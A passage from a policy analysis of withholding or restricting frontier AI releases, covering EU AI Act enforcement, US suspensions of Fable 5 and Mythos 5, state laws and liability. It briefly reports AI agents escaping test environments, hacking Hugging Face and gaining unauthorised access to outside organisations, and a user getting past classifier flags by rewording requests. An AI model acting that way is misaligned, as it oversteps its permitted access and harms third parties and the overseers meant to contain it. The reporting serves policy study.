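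The power may also be open to challenge. Article 93 does not mention interim measures. They appear in an implementing regulation, which is meant to fill in the details of the Act. A provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislature had not granted. The Commission could reply that it is only specifying how its existing power to restrict a model works in an emergency. No court has settled this, and the first provider to receive such an order would have a strong incentive to challenge it.

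### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

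The safety requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

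In November, the Commission asked the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These are good questions for a second assessment, since a company that changed nothing after such an incident would have to explain why its earlier judgement still holds.

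On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not used its Article 93 powers against either company, and none of their models had been restricted, withdrawn or recalled under the Act. A formal investigation could lead to a fine, but it would not by itself take a model off the market.

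On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict or withdraw models in extreme cases, or "even recall" them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it was new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such tests can inform the AI Office, but they are not necessarily the kind of evaluation that Article 93 requires.

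The two incidents are also an awkward first case for these powers because both happened during testing, and the Act exempts some research activities. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes its test environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers have questioned this. The dispute is much like the one over internal use, except that these models caused harm outside the company.

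Even if the Commission wins that argument, a market restriction may be the wrong remedy. Taking a product away from customers would not stop the company's engineers from running the next model in an insecure test environment. The Commission would do better to request safeguards for testing, such as stronger isolation from the internet. It needs to do an evaluation first, or get a commitment from the provider.

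### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit in charge had 36 staff in late July, days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for those who work on AI safety. If the rules cover 5 to 15 providers, as the Code's drafters assumed, the unit has two to seven people for each. That is enough to read a Model Report carefully, but probably not to repeat its most important tests within a few weeks of every launch.

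The Office can get help from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to support its testing work, and that it runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This channel may be the most useful of these for judging a release, because an employee can report a failed test that the company left out of its report. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also reported that more staff would be joining.

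Critics want the Office to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with the rest of the sequence, up to market removal and fines. They also asked for the capacity to verify what providers report. The second request seems more urgent, because the Office can't justify a restriction if it depends on the company for its evidence. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

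The Commission may still restrict a model despite its slow start. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that an official said the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Enforcement of the EU's law on large online platforms began similarly. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against several platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. After a year's delay, a social network is still the same product, but the AI model that prompted the questions may have been replaced twice.

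### The American executive order

The US federal government has no law like Article 93. Its main policy is a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper a company can decline to take part, or release its model even if the government finds a problem.

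Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. It bases this argument on what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. If the government can force one company to withdraw a model, other companies have good reason to treat the government's requests as instructions.

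The US government has one advantage over the AI Office because it gets access before release, while the AI Office typically sees a signatory's Model Report at launch. Thirty days is also longer than the 20 business days the Code suggests for most evaluations. But 30 days is the maximum, and a company that hands over a model a week before launch leaves little time to find a serious flaw and none to build a safeguard and test again.

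### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. After a report that somebody had bypassed the safeguards, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force the company to withdraw both. Some access returned on 26 June. Anthropic added new classifiers, and access was restored from 1 July.

The case broadly follows the Code's loop. A model was on the market, a reason emerged to doubt its safeguards, and the model was withdrawn, then returned with a new safeguard. It is also the clearest recent example of a government, rather than the provider, starting the loop.

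About 12 working days were available for a second assessment between the suspension and 1 July, well under the Code's suggested 20. That would be far too few to measure the model's abilities from scratch, but it may have been enough here because the earlier capability tests could largely carry over and testers could concentrate on attacking the new classifiers.

Anthropic had to test its own classifiers to know whether they worked, but a company's test of its own fix is weak evidence when it has just lost its main product because of a mistake. A test by the government or another outside body would be stronger evidence if the testers used new attacks as well as the reported one.

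Even a successful outside test would leave the decision hard to judge, because nobody outside the government knows what result it required. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government may have restored access because the new classifiers met a demanding standard, because they stopped the one bypass that had caused alarm, or because the suspension had become too damaging. These reasons would justify very different levels of confidence in the model now on sale.

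The reported bypass was a good reason to suspend Fable 5 but a weaker reason to suspend Mythos 5 as well, unless the government also doubted the vetting of Mythos partners. Someone who got past Fable's cyber classifiers would gain roughly what a vetted Mythos partner already had.

The choice of legal tool may explain part of this. Export controls restrict which technology may reach foreign countries and foreign nationals, and the two models share the same underlying technology. These controls are not designed to distinguish a model with a working classifier from the same model without one. A company that sells to the general public also cannot easily separate its American users from foreign ones, so a control on foreign access can lead it to withdraw the model for everyone.

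A decision made without the EU's involvement affected European customers. Cornelißen uses the case to advise software developers in the EU to build products that can switch quickly to another model.

### Customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government approved customers one at a time. The model had not yet reached the wider public, so OpenAI did not have to withdraw it.

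This resembles the restricted launches of Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon, except that the government helped choose the users. The government may know things about a customer that OpenAI does not, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. But approving customers individually only works for a small launch. Ten officials each reviewing five applications a day would need 200 working days for 10,000 customers, and OpenAI would have replaced the model by then.

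Customer approval can show that the first users are trustworthy, but it also provides little evidence that the safeguards will work against users who are not. OpenAI needed attack tests before opening the model to everyone, and the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in each round of its own tests. To use the limited launch as a real hold, a government would have had to say which result would end the hold.

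Because OpenAI formally agreed to the limits, there was also no order for a court to review. An excluded customer would have struggled to find out whether OpenAI or the government had turned it down, and why.

### State laws

None of the three state laws on frontier AI makes a company withhold a model simply because it is too dangerous.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent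 audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The ban did not define what made a risk unreasonable, but it would have let the state argue in court that a company should not have released a model. The final law instead lets the state penalise a company for failing to publish or report required information.

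State law can still indirectly require a developer to hold back a model. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promises not to deploy a model above a set threshold without adequate safeguards, releasing such a model without them could break state law. This depends on the framework's wording, so a company that has only promised to "consider" a pause can release the model and remain compliant. A company can also rewrite its framework before the launch.

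The Illinois audits could make this indirect route more effective. An auditor with access to internal records may find that a company ignored its own threshold, which readers of its public reports would probably miss. But an annual audit may come many months after the release, so it is more likely to deter future violations than to stop the current one.

### Proposals for a federal hold

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

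The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. If the government can only block models, a developer may release one whenever officials have not acted, so an understaffed regulator would miss some dangerous models. Requiring approval would keep every advanced model off the market until someone had reviewed it, though an understaffed regulator would then delay harmless ones.

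Which mistake is worse depends on the model. Delaying a frontier model a few weeks for a proper check seems reasonable, since nobody has yet seen how people will misuse it, but the same delay would achieve little for one of many small updates to a model that has already passed. An approval rule therefore needs something like the Code's shortcut for similar models, or the regulator will spend much of its time on releases that pose no new danger.

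Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could still block a dangerous model, but developers would know less beforehand about what counts as dangerous. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so it would cover development as well as release. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and developers replace models so quickly that the ones that prompted the draft would be obsolete by then.

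Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also proposed legislation that would allow a legal hold on a model. The best argument for the proposal is that it would bind all developers. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on the grounds that a careful company loses ground if the others continue, and a law that applies to all of them would remove this reason. The proposal can also look like an attempt to bind competitors, because Anthropic had just delayed its own next model.

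A proposal can have flawed details even if a leading developer supports it. Large companies can afford evaluations and lawyers more easily than small ones, so they may favour rules that keep new competitors out. A useful test for any of these bills is whether it would have stopped a release that the companies backing it wanted to make.

### How the two routes compare

| | European Union | United States |
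|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act | Export controls for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; a government request for GPT-5.6 |
| Reasons | The Commission must explain requests for information and access, and send its findings before imposing a fine | A reported bypass of safeguards in Anthropic's case; the testing framework is not public |
| Appeal | The Court of Justice can review every decision | Limited for export controls; no formal order to challenge after a voluntary request |
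| Conditions for release | The Commission can make a provider's commitments binding | No published pass mark |
| Use by early December 2026 | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Two models suspended and later restored, one launch limited |

A US export-control order is harder to challenge in court than an EU recall. American companies can normally challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary or badly reasoned, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, partly because they concern national security. A company can still bring some claims, such as that the government violated the Constitution, but it will be much harder to get a court to examine whether the risk was real. In the EU, the provider could ask the Court to check whether a recall was necessary.

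The American route was far quicker. The Commerce Department acted three days after the release, while the Commission spent more than three months on requests and replies after its powers began. This is partly because the Commission was investigating incidents that had already happened during tests, whereas the reported bypass concerned a product anyone could use. The EU's powers also had not yet begun in June, so the AI Office could not have ordered Fable 5 suspended.

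If the same thing happened now, the Commission could try an interim order. It would first have to find an apparent infringement of the Act, which might take longer than three days, and it would have to defend the finding in court. These requirements make a mistaken suspension less likely, but they also increase the risk of a dangerous delay. The provider of a hosted model can avoid much of that delay by restricting access itself, as Measure 4.2 of the Code requires if the provider can no longer judge the risks acceptable.

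The US government could fix the biggest weakness of its approach without a new law. When it suspends a model, it could publish what kind of safeguard failure justifies the suspension, who will test the repair, and what test result will end the suspension, while keeping the details of the attack secret. It could start from Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published when Fable 5 returned. But the government should set its own scale, because a company whose product is off the market has a strong incentive to class a jailbreak as minor.

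## What delaying or limiting a release gains and costs

Most people who would use a withheld model would do nothing harmful with it, so a hold needs a good justification, whether a company or a government imposes it. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Some harm after release is irreversible, whereas a developer can always release a withheld model later.
2. Safeguards improve with time.
3. Defenders with early access can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same capability.
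4. A developer that can't sell a model until it is safe has a reason to build safeguards sooner.

When a hold should end depends on its main benefit. A hold can end on a fixed date if the main benefit is early access for defenders, but if it is better safeguards, the hold should end only when those safeguards pass a test.

### Irreversible harm

If criminals use a model to steal medical records, withdrawing the model doesn't get the records back. This has already happened with models less capable than the ones companies now hold back. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was not very skilled, and even edited his CV on the server he used for the attacks. He gave the models vague instructions, and they found the weaknesses and wrote the attack code.

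Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A patient may die waiting for a drug that the model would have helped develop, or attackers may hit a hospital through a flaw the model would have found. Irreversibility therefore favours a hold only if the harm from releasing is more likely or much worse than the harm from waiting. That is plausible for a model that gives real help with a pathogen, but much less so for one that makes fraud slightly cheaper.

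### Whether safeguards improve

In the Anthropic study of four classifier systems, the rate of serious flaws fell by about 70% from the first system to the last. But delay alone does not improve safeguards. The improvement came from engineering, and a company can do much of that work while selling access to a hosted model.

Cybersecurity is a hard case because criminals and professional testers ask for the same things. The hacker Uren describes said he had permission to test the companies' systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each flag by rewording the request. A better classifier can't reliably detect a lie about permission, so checking who the user is may help more.

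A delay of a few weeks may be too short to develop adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated in a 22 May update that no one, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards for models like Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards 18 days later, and the US government suspended the model within three days over a reported bypass.

### What defenders did with early access

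Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, is the best test so far of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and Mozilla's better methods of using them, so early access does not explain all of the increase.

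The results are weaker for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 2 November, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to find 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). It had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629, about one in eight of those reported.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher count of 629 includes all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure because a fix protects users whether or not anyone replies to Anthropic. Neither figure includes repairs that partners made to their own software, which outsiders can't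 see.

The main limit on what a delay can achieve is the number of people available to check and repair flaws. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that a team handling security reports for JavaScript projects stopped all work for almost three weeks in the autumn, after months of record numbers of reports. Paying maintainers would probably achieve more than extending a hold by another month.

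A fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, did the same for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Defenders who find flaws quickly but distribute updates slowly could therefore make their users less safe for a while.

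It is also unclear how much the repaired flaws matter. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was overstated. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the important flaws before attackers could exploit them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

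Recent attacks are better evidence of the limits of a head start. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates and there had been no comparable rise in attacks. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. Early access to a frontier model helps against sophisticated attacks that are still rare, but it does little for a company that leaves its passwords exposed.

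### How long the head start lasts

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, and open-weight models are the hardest to keep from attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as the time defenders have to prepare. Epoch AI and *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzes 17 benchmarks, also estimate this lag.

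| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General capability, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
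| *How far behind are open models?* | General capability, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train on similar questions. But AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber capability seems to have narrowed. AISI doesn't know whether open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

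The lag also varies by task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks.

Four months gives defenders little time. By convention, software makers get up to 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. If a maker uses all of that time, a four-month lag leaves users about four weeks to install the update, and a seven-month lag leaves about 17. Neither is enough for equipment whose owners update it once a year.

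### Which models attackers use

Holding back a hosted model achieves little if attackers mostly use downloaded ones. The evidence on which kind they use is mixed. Transmit Security, a security vendor, cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. This is weak evidence of use, because ChatGPT is also the best-known model among the general public. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* gives a more direct example of a hacking tool that was advertised as custom-made but ran partly on Gemini. Criminals steal customers' API keys to get this kind of access.

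By November, the NCSC was attributing the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Attackers therefore seem to use both open and hosted models. Account checks and classifiers on hosted models can still stop some attackers, but the share they can stop will probably fall as open models improve.

A temporary hold can give defenders some time to improve security against the most advanced attacks, even if it doesn't keep the capability secret forever. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on better security. He is right about ordinary hacking, for which older models are already good enough.

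### The incentive to build safeguards

Johnson reports that Dario Amodei has considered two ways to slow AI development. One is to limit the computing power available for AI research, and the other is to block training and deployment until developers have matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards developers for building safer technology.

Barring a developer from releasing a model without safeguards gives it a financial reason to finish them sooner. Suppose a model would earn €40 million a week, and the developer could spend €30 million to finish a classifier three weeks early. That spending would bring in €120 million of extra sales if the developer can't sell the model without the classifier, but none if the model is already on sale.

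But a hold gives the developer a commercial reason to finish the safeguard only if the hold ends when the safeguard passes its test. Under a fixed six-week hold, the developer has no commercial reason to finish in three weeks, or to finish at all. Tying release to a test also gives the developer a reason to make the test easier, so someone else should set the test or at least run it.

Little direct evidence supports this premise. Anthropic added new classifiers and regained full access for its customers within three weeks of the June suspension, which is consistent with a strong incentive. Nobody knows how quickly it would have fixed the flaw if the model had stayed on sale.

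### A six-week delay when a rival needs four

A hypothetical developer has a finished hosted model and a weak classifier. If it releases the model now, criminals will use it to carry out 10 successful attacks a week. If it waits six weeks, it will have a better classifier that cuts the attacks to 2 a week. In four weeks, a rival will release an equally capable model with an equally weak classifier.

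The delay denies the capability to attackers for four weeks at most, which prevents 4 × 10 = 40 attacks. In weeks five and six, they can use the rival's model, so the delay prevents nothing. The better classifier then works from week seven for as long as the developer offers the model. Over the rest of the year, it blocks up to:

46 weeks × 8 attacks = 368 attacks

The total depends on what the blocked attackers do next.

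| Blocked attackers who succeed with the rival's model instead | Attacks prevented by the delay | Attacks prevented by the classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 368 | 408 |
| Half | 40 | 184 | 224 |
| All | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The classifier prevents more attacks than the delay does unless about nine in ten blocked attackers succeed elsewhere. More of them will succeed elsewhere if the rival's model is open-weight, although they would need hardware and some skill to run a large model.

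This comparison overstates the benefit of the hold if the developer would have improved the classifier anyway. If the developer would have released the model at once and still installed the better classifier after six weeks, the hold prevents only the 40 attacks. If the developer would have taken 20 weeks without the pressure of lost sales, the hold gets the classifier installed 14 weeks sooner and prevents up to 14 × 8 = 112 more attacks. Most of the potential gain therefore depends on lost sales making the developer work faster, which is the premise with the least evidence.

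### Lost benefits and concentrated access

Limiting what a model will do can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face last summer, restrictions on Anthropic's model blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the attack, according to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords in the logs from reaching an outside company.

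A provider could avoid much of this loss with a fast emergency route for verified victims of an attack. Older models also remain available during a hold. In three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. While a hold lasts, people lose only the new model's advantage over the best alternative. That loss is small for routine office work but could be large for medical research, which is a reason to give researchers early access and remove only the dangerous features.

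Limited access favours organisations that are already powerful. Most of the launch partners that Anthropic (2026) named for Glasswing were very large companies. Starting with such companies makes sense because repairs to their software protect everyone who uses it. But a partner may be able to use the model to improve its products while smaller competitors wait, and a government with early access could keep a flaw secret and use it for spying. Contracts can require partners to use the model only for defence and to report flaws within a set time, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a government complies. Tse and colleagues see open release as a way to spread the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries. Holding a model back offers no equivalent way to do this.

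### Rivals, outside checks and internal use

A careful developer that holds back may lose customers to a careless one. In the example, the rival is the only seller for two weeks, and some customers will stay with it. If the rival's safeguards remain worse, the hold could increase the total number of attacks. The problem grows the longer the hold lasts, so a developer acting alone should be wary of holding back long after an equivalent model is available, unless its own safeguards are still improving.

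A rule for all developers would remove most of this disadvantage, but only if it covered open-weight models. The US voluntary review has not covered them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Outside researchers can't properly check a model that they can't use. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI had access and counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, which is good evidence against his view. Schneier also objects, fairly, that Anthropic asks the public to trust figures it won't explain in detail.

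Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can check later that the company didn't change the details. But a fingerprint doesn't show whether an unpublished flaw is real or serious. Independent evaluators need access during the hold to judge that.

Holding back a release may shift risk to internal use, where the law is less clear. Martin notes that when models reached real systems during tests last summer, most got in by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. Keeping those models off the market would not have prevented this. A developer that withholds a model because it might act without permission should therefore also restrict its own staff's use of the model.

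### Holding back compared with liability

Liability, the main alternative to a hold, lets the developer decide whether to release a model but makes it pay for harm the model causes. This works well when the harm is modest and traceable. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, a court can use the logs to establish what happened and put a value on the loss, and the developer can pay. Other customers don't have to wait for the product, and the developer, which knows its model best, decides which precautions are worth the cost.

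Liability works badly when the harm could exceed what the developer can pay. Take a company with assets of €10 billion, and a model with a 1% chance of causing €200 billion of harm:

Expected harm to society: 1% × €200 billion = €2 billion

Expected cost to the company: 1% × €10 billion = €100 million

A €500 million safeguard that removes the risk is well worth it for society, but it costs the company five times what the company expects to save. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the insured amount. Holding back the model until the safeguard works does not depend on how much the company can pay.

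Victims must also prove which model the attacker used. The logs of a hosted model may show this, but the developer has no logs for a copy the attacker downloaded. If victims can prove the link in only one case in five, the company's expected cost falls to €20 million. Lawsuits can take years, while developers replace their models within months.

Holding back a model protects only against dangers that somebody thought to test for. Liability still applies when a model causes harm that nobody foresaw, although a court may be reluctant to blame the developer for it. Relying on liability also costs less for the many small updates that would otherwise have to wait for review.

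Holding back a model works better than liability for severe, irreversible harm that tests can detect in advance, while liability works better for harm that money can repair. For the most capable models, it makes sense to use both. A developer whose model passes the tests should remain liable, because otherwise it has little reason to make the model safer than the tests require. The test results from the hold would also show a court what the developer knew when it released the model.
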